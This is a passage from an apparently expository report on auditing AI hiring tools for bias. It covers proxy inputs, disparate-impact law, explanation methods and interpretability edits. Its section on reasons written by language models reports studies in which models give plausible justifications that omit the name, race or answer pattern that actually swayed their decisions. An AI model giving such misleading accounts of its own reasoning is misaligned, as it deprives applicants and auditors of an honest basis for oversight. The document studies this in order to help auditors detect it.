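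Evidence that a model can infer a trait does not show which group it will favour. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that the 29 models it tested tended to favour female and Black candidates and penalize disabled candidates. None of these studies tested age, which graduation dates and length of experience can easily reveal.

### Dialect

The way people write can also suggest their race. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on tweets in African American English and Standard American English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning. Although the prompts never mentioned race, the models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. When the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly, GPT-3.5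 and GPT-4 produced only positive stereotypes, so a test that named the group would have missed the problem.

Those models are now old, but later ones have shown similar bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and laziness. Dialect bias grew when the models compared two tweets side by side, as a tool that ranks candidates might do, though it did not grow consistently in other versions of Llama. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found dialect bias, including against Nigerian Pidgin, in judgments about housing.

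Most people write résumés in standard English, so these results may have little bearing on résumé screening. They are more relevant to tools that assess informal language, such as answers to a chatbot or transcripts of interviews. An auditor of such a tool could submit matched answers in two dialects, as Hofmann and colleagues did with tweets.

### How auditors look for proxy inputs

An auditor can start by training a separate model to predict race, sex or age from the hiring tool's inputs, then testing it on applicants left out of the training. The auditor needs applicants' records and group labels, and may have to infer the labels, but does not need access to the tool. If the predictions are no better than chance, the inputs probably contain little information about the trait. Accurate predictions show only that the tool could be using that information. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven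 Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) points out that with enough inputs, one can expect to predict any protected trait.

Anupam Datta, who also worked on the Google advert experiment, and his colleagues therefore measure two things together. The first is how strongly an input X is associated with a trait Z:

d = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about the input once the trait is known, H(Z|X) is the reverse, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 0 if the input and the trait are unrelated and 1 if each completely determines the other.

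The second measure is influence, the probability that the decision changes when the auditor replaces one applicant's value for the input with that of another applicant chosen at random and leaves everything else the same.

In the earlier example, the association between career breaks and sex is only about 0.05. A random swap changes an applicant's break status 37.5% of the time. If half of the people with breaks would meet the tool's other criteria, half of those changes alter the decision, so the influence is about 0.19.

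This input alone produces an impact ratio of 0.67, even though its association is only 0.05. In the New Haven firefighters' promotion exams from *Ricci*, Datta and colleagues found associations of 0.051 and 0.060 between race and eligibility for the two ranks, even though everyone eligible for promotion to lieutenant was white. Barocas notes that a correlation with a protected trait becomes worrying at no obvious point. Auditors who set a threshold should explain why they chose it.

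Datta and colleagues also apply the two measures to calculations inside a model, which requires access to the model's code. They give the example of a bank that uses postcodes to favour white neighbourhoods. To hide the pattern, it also offers loans to people elsewhere who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably decline. The approval rates for the two races could then be equal, but the code would contain a step that sorts people by race.

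The researchers tried their method on about 48,000 records from a public dataset, after removing the field for sex. They trained a decision tree, a model that makes predictions through a series of questions, to predict who earned over $50,000 a year. The first question was about relationship status, with answers including "husband" and "wife". Their repair program then simplified another part of the tree to reduce the influence of that question. Such repairs usually make the model somewhat less accurate.

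The method checks each calculation separately, so it can miss weak signals that have a large effect only when combined. The researchers' program also did not handle deep learning models, the kind behind today's chatbots, and it assumed that the company would cooperate.

The most direct test of a suspected proxy is to remove it, retrain the model and measure how accuracy and the gap between groups change. If the gap narrows and accuracy holds up, the employer has little reason to keep the input. But the retrained model may reconstruct the removed input from others. For example, graduation year and total years of work could often reveal who had taken a career break. The auditor might then see no change and wrongly conclude that career breaks had never mattered. Removing related inputs together makes this mistake less likely.

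| Test | Access needed | Weakness when the signal is spread over many inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the trait from the inputs | Applicants' inputs and group labels | Can detect the combined signal but not whether the tool uses it |
| Measure association and influence | Inputs, group labels and the ability to query the model; its code for calculations inside it | Each input may look harmless on its own |
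| Remove an input and retrain | Training data, the training program, group labels and performance records | Other inputs may replace the one removed |

### Masking and intent

Evidence that a tool relies on a proxy input does not show that anyone meant it to. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) describes how an employer could mask intentional discrimination by choosing inputs or training examples that put a group at a disadvantage. Because the result can look like an honest mistake, proving intent usually requires evidence of people's conduct, such as emails, or records showing that developers kept an input after learning that it harmed one group and did not improve accuracy.

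The law does not treat an input that correlates with a protected trait as the trait itself. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before his pension would have vested at ten years' service. The Supreme Court held that firing someone for his years of service is not necessarily age discrimination, because an employer can consider service while ignoring age. It left open the possibility of liability if an employer targets people close to a pension because it assumes they are old.

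*Hazen Paper* makes it hard to prove disparate treatment just by showing that a tool penalizes long experience. It does not prevent disparate-impact claims, which the Supreme Court recognized under the age statute in 2005. But an employer can defeat such a claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity under Title VII.

### Useful and accidental proxies

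Prince and Schwarcz would limit the term "proxy discrimination" to cases in which an input is useful to the company at least partly because it carries information about a protected trait. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for genes linked to cancer. Membership is a proxy for genetic information because it is useful to the insurer as a sign of genetic risk. Membership may also correlate with race, but that correlation is accidental if membership predicts claims equally well among people of the same race.

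An auditor can apply this distinction by checking whether an input still predicts the outcome after taking the protected trait into account. Suppose that biased managers gave good ratings to 60% of men and 50% of women, and that career breaks made no difference within either sex. If breaks are as common among these employees as among the applicants in the earlier example, women make up 80% of those with a break and 40% of the rest. Good ratings then go to 52% of people with a break and 56% of people without one. A model that isn't given people's sex would learn to mark down career breaks, although they predict ratings only because they are a clue to sex.

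Prince and Schwarcz describe three ways in which a trait can help to predict an outcome:

- The trait itself may cause the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease does.
- The trait may stand in for a cause that nobody can readily measure. Insurers, for example, have used sex as a clue to how carefully young people drive.
- The trait may stand in for something measurable that is missing from the data. If a job requires tall people but the model doesn't know applicants' heights, it may look for clues to their sex.

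In the last case, giving the model applicants' heights could stop it from relying on inputs that stand in for sex. But it might not close the gap, because a height requirement also rejects more women than men. The employer would still need to show that the job requires that height. Prince and Schwarcz acknowledge that several of these mechanisms often operate at once, which makes them very difficult to separate in practice.

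Courts have no consistent definition of a proxy. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* notes that they have treated location and ancestry as proxies for race, but not some hairstyles strongly associated with race. It argues that what counts as a proxy is a political and moral choice that cannot be settled by statistics. An auditor can measure how strongly an input predicts race and how much it affects the score, but someone still has to decide whether the employer may use it.

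### The employers' reply

Employers can reply that many of these inputs measure real qualifications. Years of experience correlate with age, and the ability to lift heavy loads correlates with sex, but both can matter for a job. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, Mandarin was a strong clue to ethnicity and irrelevant to the jobs on offer, but it would be a qualification for a job serving Mandarin-speaking customers. A rule against every input correlated with a protected trait would leave employers with very little information for judging applicants.

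This is a good argument against deleting inputs automatically, and it is strongest when an input measures something the job requires or predicts performance both among men and among women. It is much weaker for a verb or hobby that happens to appear on successful employees' résumés. The measure of performance also matters, since managers' ratings can be biased, as in the example above.

A strict hiring rule can also prevent an employer from collecting the evidence needed to justify it. A tool that rejects everyone with a career break produces no record of how such people perform on the job. The employer would need data from before it adopted the rule, or from a trial in which it hired some of them.

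### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Even a justified input may have a less harmful substitute. Developers can often build several models that predict performance about equally well but select different people. A model with a smaller gap in selection rates between groups could be the less discriminatory alternative that an applicant needs at the third step of a disparate-impact case.

To look for a less discriminatory model, a developer trains many versions with different inputs and settings, then compares their accuracy and impact ratios on the same people. The repair program that Datta and colleagues describe can also produce candidate models. The law professor Cofone recommends altering the training data to prevent a disparate impact, because blocking inputs is ineffective.

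The table shows how a search might turn out for the career-break tool. The figures are invented, and every version passes the same total number of applicants.

| Version | Accuracy | Women who pass | Men who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject anyone with a career break | 71% | 30% | 45% | 0.67 |
| Reject only people with breaks of over two years | 71% | 35% | 40% | 0.88 |
| Ignore career breaks | 68% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 1.00 |

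On these figures, the employer would find it hard to justify the original rule, because the two-year version is just as accurate and has a smaller gap. It is debatable whether ignoring breaks altogether is an equally effective alternative. If the developer measured accuracy on 1,000 people, each figure has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, so the apparent loss of accuracy may be partly luck. The best of several hundred versions may also have come first by luck, so the developer should test it again on new data.

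Employers who worry that choosing a model for its effect on women or minorities is itself disparate treatment can more easily defend a search conducted before the tool goes into use than a change made after they have seen who passed. *Ricci* concerned an exam that people had already taken, and the Supreme Court said in that case that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, so the chosen model must apply the same rule to all applicants.

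Outsiders can rarely run the search, but they can ask the vendor how many versions it tried and what accuracy and impact ratio each had.

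## Explaining why a model ranked or rejected someone

Someone who calls a hiring model a "black box" may mean that nobody knows whether its results differ by race, sex or age, that nobody knows which inputs cause a difference, or that nobody can follow the calculation behind a particular score. An auditor can often solve one of these problems without solving the others. Comparing selection rates between groups can reveal a gap, and changing or removing an input can show whether it matters. Explaining the calculation is the hardest, because a large language model performs billions of arithmetic operations on each résumé, and few of them correspond to anything a recruiter would recognise.

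A discrimination claim seldom depends on how the model calculated its result. In a disparate-impact case, particular inputs matter mainly when the applicant proposes an alternative. For a disparate-treatment case under Title VII, the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995) requires only that race or sex was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also played a part. If a tool keeps accepting a résumé under one group's names and rejecting it under another's, that is evidence of such a factor, however the tool reaches its decisions. It is less clear whether a model's reliance on a name counts as the employer's motive. People who want to know why a tool rejected them do need an explanation of that decision.

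### When a whole decision process counts as one practice

Title VII requires the applicant to show that "each particular challenged employment practice causes a disparate impact". The two sides can disagree about whether a hiring model is one practice or several. If the whole tool is one practice, the applicant only has to compare the people it assessed with the people it selected. If each input is a separate practice, the applicant has to isolate the effect of career breaks, for example, from that of job titles, which is very hard without access to the model.

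The statute makes an exception for applicants who can demonstrate that the elements of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", allowing them to treat the whole process as one practice. A memorandum that Congress named as the provision's official legislative history gives the example of height and weight requirements used together to measure strength.

Many models seem to fit the exception. Suppose a tool rejects only applicants who have both a career break and part-time work on their résumés, and more women than men have both. The tool would reject nobody if it treated everyone as having no career break, or if it treated everyone as having no part-time work. Each input therefore appears to account for the entire gap, and neither has a separate share of it. A large model contains very many such combinations. But the applicant has to prove that the elements are inseparable,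 and a vendor could respond with software that assigns each input a share of every score.

The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* got past the first stage without relying on the exception. *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (Law and the Workplace, 2024) reports that their original complaint failed partly because it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" it challenged. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judge later accepted that using algorithmic tools to screen applicants was a specific enough practice. Workday's argument that each customer configures the features separately could reopen the issue.

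Explanations would become more valuable if courts adopted the causation standard in the Justice Department's 2026 opinion, which requires applicants to show from their first filing that the challenged practice itself caused the gap. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that an employer cannot justify a practice without knowing which one is being challenged. That is a good reason to distinguish a screening tool from the interview that follows it, but a weaker reason to separate the inputs of one model, since an employer can defend the overall score by showing that it predicts performance. The opinion does not mention the statute's exception for inseparable elements, which remains in force. If courts nevertheless demanded proof about each input, applicants would need an explanation of the model before they had any right to see it.

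### How post-hoc explanations work

Most post-hoc explanations change a model's inputs and measure how the score responds. Three methods are common.

Local approximation, best known from a 2016 program called LIME, replaces the model with a simple formula that works for applicants like the one in question. The program makes thousands of altered copies of one application and obtains the model's score for each. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to those scores, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original. The weights serve as the explanation, and might show that each extra year of experience lowers this applicant's score by about two points. They depend on how the program alters the application and which copies it treats as close.

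Shapley values come from a 1953 method for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort, by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. The calculation starts from the average score, reveals the applicant's actual inputs one at a time and records how much the score moves at each step. Because the order can matter, it averages over every possible order. For input i out of n, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

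where the sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's average score when only the inputs in S are known. The values for all the inputs add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate the values or use shortcuts.

In the tool that rejects people with both a career break and part-time work, whichever input is revealed second triggers the rejection. Each input comes second in half of the possible orders, so Shapley values assign each one half the responsibility when the comparison is with an applicant who has neither. This is a reasonable convention for dividing responsibility, but it does not show that the two inputs acted separately. An applicant could make that point to a vendor that uses Shapley values to argue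 that its model's elements can be separated.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the application that would have reversed the decision, such as 15 years' experience instead of 20. It is easy for applicants to understand, and the vendor does not have to reveal the model. The EU's top court has suggested that this kind of information might satisfy the right to an explanation, while Colorado's notices need only describe the tool's role. But many different changes may have reversed the same decision. If an applicant would have passed with either another certificate or another postcode, the vendor can choose to mention only the certificate.

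### Two models that make the same decisions

Suppose everyone in an applicant pool started work in the year they graduated, so years of experience and years since graduation are always equal. Two models each start applicants at 100 points and pass anyone who scores at least 70. Model A subtracts two points for each year of experience, and Model B subtracts two points for each year since graduation. Under both models, the average applicant, with 10 years of each, scores 80 and passes, while an applicant with 20 years of each scores 60 and fails.

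| Explanation of the failing score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Local approximation, varying the inputs separately | Two points lost per year of experience | Two points lost per year since graduation |
| Shapley values, varying the inputs separately | Experience −20, graduation 0 | Experience 0, graduation −20 |
| Shapley values, keeping the inputs together | Experience −10, graduation −10 | Experience −10, graduation −10 |
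| Counterfactual | Would pass with 15 years' experience | Would pass if graduation were 15 years ago |

Each applicant in the pool gets the same score from both models, so the models have the same effect on older applicants. But the explanation of model A sounds like a concern about overqualified staff, and the explanation of model B sounds like age discrimination. An auditor who relied on the explanations could treat the two models very differently.

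The third row is the same for both models, but it attributes part of each model's score to an input that the model does not use. Varying the inputs separately shows which ones the model uses, while keeping them together shows what information the score reflects. Shapley values can legitimately be calculated either way, so a published audit should state which method it used.

An auditor with black-box access could distinguish the models by testing them on an invented applicant who graduated 20 years ago but has only 10 years' experience. Model A would score this applicant 80 and model B would score them 60. People who took ten years out to raise children can have the same record, so the choice of model would affect hiring if they applied.

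### When explanations disagree

Explanation methods can also disagree about the same model. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on eight models and four datasets. The methods often differed on which inputs were most important and in what order. Krishna and colleagues also interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom had met the problem in their daily work, and found no principled way in which people decided which explanation to believe.

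Later researchers have tried to reduce the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that different methods explain it more consistently, which lets the developer adjust how much the methods disagree. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) measured disagreement between explanations of models that summarise text, and explored reducing it by explaining a text in segments. More agreement would make explanations easier to use, but it would not make them correct, because two methods that test a model on the same unrealistic applicants can agree and both be misleading.

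Developers can also make a discriminatory model produce explanations that hide the discrimination. An auditor should therefore treat an explanation as a hypothesis to test. If an explanation gives graduation year as the main reason for a rejection, the auditor can change that year on several hundred real applications and count how many decisions change.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by not using black-box models for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation can't match a model completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some people, and nobody can be sure which people.

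Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. In criminal justice, for example, three short rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used. A similar hiring model might give two points for a nursing licence and one for every two years on a hospital ward. An applicant could check their score by hand, and an auditor could see at once whether the model penalised career breaks.

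The main objection to readable models is that they work best when the inputs are already meaningful facts, a limit that Rudin acknowledges. An employer first has to extract facts such as "years of relevant experience" from résumés and interview recordings, and if it uses a language model to do so, it has only moved the black box to an earlier step. Readable models can also take more work to build, and rivals can copy them more easily.

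A readable model can still be unfair. The three rules for predicting rearrest openly use sex, and a requirement of five years' unbroken experience is clear but can screen out more women than men. People may also make poor use of a readable model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

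Rudin's argument is strong for tools that score the answers on an application form, but much weaker for tools that process free text. A vendor of a form-scoring tool can build a readable version, run both versions on the same applicants and report how much accuracy the opaque one adds. If it adds almost no accuracy, the vendor has little reason to keep it.

### Reasons written by a language model

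Unlike older models, a language model can write out reasons for its answer in ordinary English, often before giving the answer. This text, called a chain of thought, may not be an accurate record of the decision, even though it reads like one, as Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. On questions about social stereotypes, the models justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

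In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found the same problem in hiring. They gave models 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changing only the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt also used one of four wordings to tell the model not to discriminate. When the prompts included little other context, the racial gaps were close to zero.

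The gaps grew when the researchers added details that a real employer might include. When given Meta's name, office locations and a description of its culture from its careers page, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points when they answered only yes or no. The gap for Mistral Small, an open-weight model, rose from 2 points to 11. Across all the tests, interview rates differed by up to 12 points, and any bias favoured Black candidates and women. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

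Asking models for reasons before the answer eliminated the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In the Singapore experiment by Tan and colleagues, asking for explanations sometimes increased the disparities. Because writing out reasons can change the decision, an auditor should test a tool the way the employer uses it, with or without explanations.

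Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasons for any mention of race or sex, first by keyword and then with GPT-4o, and found none. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. With an overall acceptance rate of about 39%, that gap corresponds to an impact ratio of roughly 0.76. Changing the name changed the decision on 63 résumés, and in none of those cases did the reasoning mention race or sex.

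In one pair, the candidate had two decades of technical work, mostly in the military. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it cited a lack of experience at a modern technology company as a reason for rejection. Each explanation is reasonable on its own. A recruiter who read only one could not tell whether the name had made a difference, and an auditor would need many such pairs to rule out chance.

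### What later tests confirm and correct

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for factors that influence models' decisions but that the models omit from their stated reasons. One language model reads 30 applications and suggests traits that might affect a decision. The system then creates paired versions of many applications, with and without each trait, and counts the pairs in which the tested model's decision changes. It reports a trait if significantly more of these changes go in one direction than the other and the tested model cites the trait in its written reasons in no more than 30% of those pairs.

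In the hiring test, the system found unstated effects of sex in five of seven models, all in favour of women, and unstated effects of race in five, all in favour of Black candidates. Most of the effects were 3 to 5 points. This supports the 2025 results, though not independently, because both studies used the same collection of résumés. The method needs only a model's outputs, so an outside auditor can use it if the tool shows its reasons.

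Arcuschin and colleagues also found that models mention race and sex more often than the 2025 study suggested. One race-related trait appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. One Grok response described a female candidate as "likely underrepresented minority based on name". These mentions were not all admissions that the trait affected the decision, because the system counted a trait as cited even when the response dismissed it as irrelevant. A dismissed trait can still influence the model.

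The size of the bias depends heavily on the test. Karvonen and Marks found a racial gap of at least 6 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash when they included text about Meta's culture. Gao and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in the same model, but it was only 0.4 points. They gave the model the employer's name, the job title and the location, but no description of the company's culture. They also used different résumés, so context may not explain the whole difference.

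### Looking and reaching inside the model

Because instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models' internal workings. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers fed the models synthetic examples associated with Black and white people, and calculated the average difference between the two sets of activations. That difference gives a direction, u, along which the activations carry information about race. They found a direction for sex in the same way. At every layer of the model, they then replaced the activations v with

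v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u measures how far the activations lie along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every applicant to the midpoint, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every test, and usually to under one. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or at a mostly white one, such as Georgetown or Emory. The models had favoured candidates from the Black colleges, but researchers could not tell from the outputs alone whether this was because of race or something else about the colleges, such as prestige. They had found the race direction using examples unrelated to colleges, so the edit's success here is good evidence that race was at least part of the reason.

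The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, it also raised the share of candidates accepted by the smaller of two Gemma-3 models from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But raising white candidates' acceptance rate to that of Black candidates would close an 11-point gap and lift the average by less than six points, and a similar correction for sex would still not explain the whole rise. The edit probably also made the model less strict, so an employer would need to check again that the model's scores predict performance.

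A difference in how a model represents groups of people does not prove that its decisions about them differ. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a direction in the activations of three small open models that represents a person's expertise. Shifting the activations along it changed hiring decisions a great deal. In Gemma-2-2B, the hiring rate rose from about 50% to 75% when they were shifted one way and fell to 25% when they were shifted the other way. The internal expertise scores differed by race and sex, but the hiring rates did not differ significantly.

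Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests can underestimate bias, because a hidden difference might affect decisions under other conditions. That is a good reason to test the model in more contexts, but a hidden difference would not establish a disparate impact, which requires a difference in results. The label on an internal direction can also be misleading. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often scored higher on the direction labelled "expertise" than accepted candidates did.

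Karvonen and Marks tried to use internal signals to predict which models would become biased in realistic settings. They saw a suggestive pattern but had too few models to be confident, and they could not consistently predict which anti-bias instructions would fail. Tools that let a recruiter inspect a model's internals are still at the design stage. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) sketches one called Causal Auditor.

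Access to a model at different stages of training can help show where a bias came from. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after the later training that teaches them to follow instructions and human preferences. That training made the advantage for women and for Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. This supports Gao and colleagues' untested suggestion that later training had reversed the older bias against Black candidates.

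The same training also made the models three to five times as responsive to qualifications. Before it, they barely distinguished good candidates from bad ones, so much of the increase in bias came from models starting to respond to the application at all. Wang and colleagues also examined Olmo-3, whose developers publish its training data. By the model's last layer, the later training had shifted the internal signals for women and Black people towards hiring and the signal for disabled people away from it. Disability also appeared less often than race or sex in the safety examples about how people treat a group. That could explain the difference, but the evidence is a correlation in one family of models.

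Few auditors of hiring tools could repeat this work. A vendor that rents a closed model from a large AI company does not have the model's weights, so it cannot give them to an auditor. The table below shows which claims each kind of evidence can support.

| Evidence | Claims it can support | Claims it cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, including controlled tests | Selection rates differ between groups; changing a name or another input changes decisions; written reasons leave out something that affected the decision | Why the model responds to an input; how it behaves in contexts nobody has tested |
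| Post-hoc explanations and written reasons | Certain inputs deserve a test; a particular change would have helped one applicant, if rerunning the model confirms it | An input caused the gap between groups; the model did not use race or sex |
| Model internals and training stages | An internal signal for race or sex affects decisions; an input such as a college works partly through that signal; later training strengthened the effect | Real applicants from one group got worse results |
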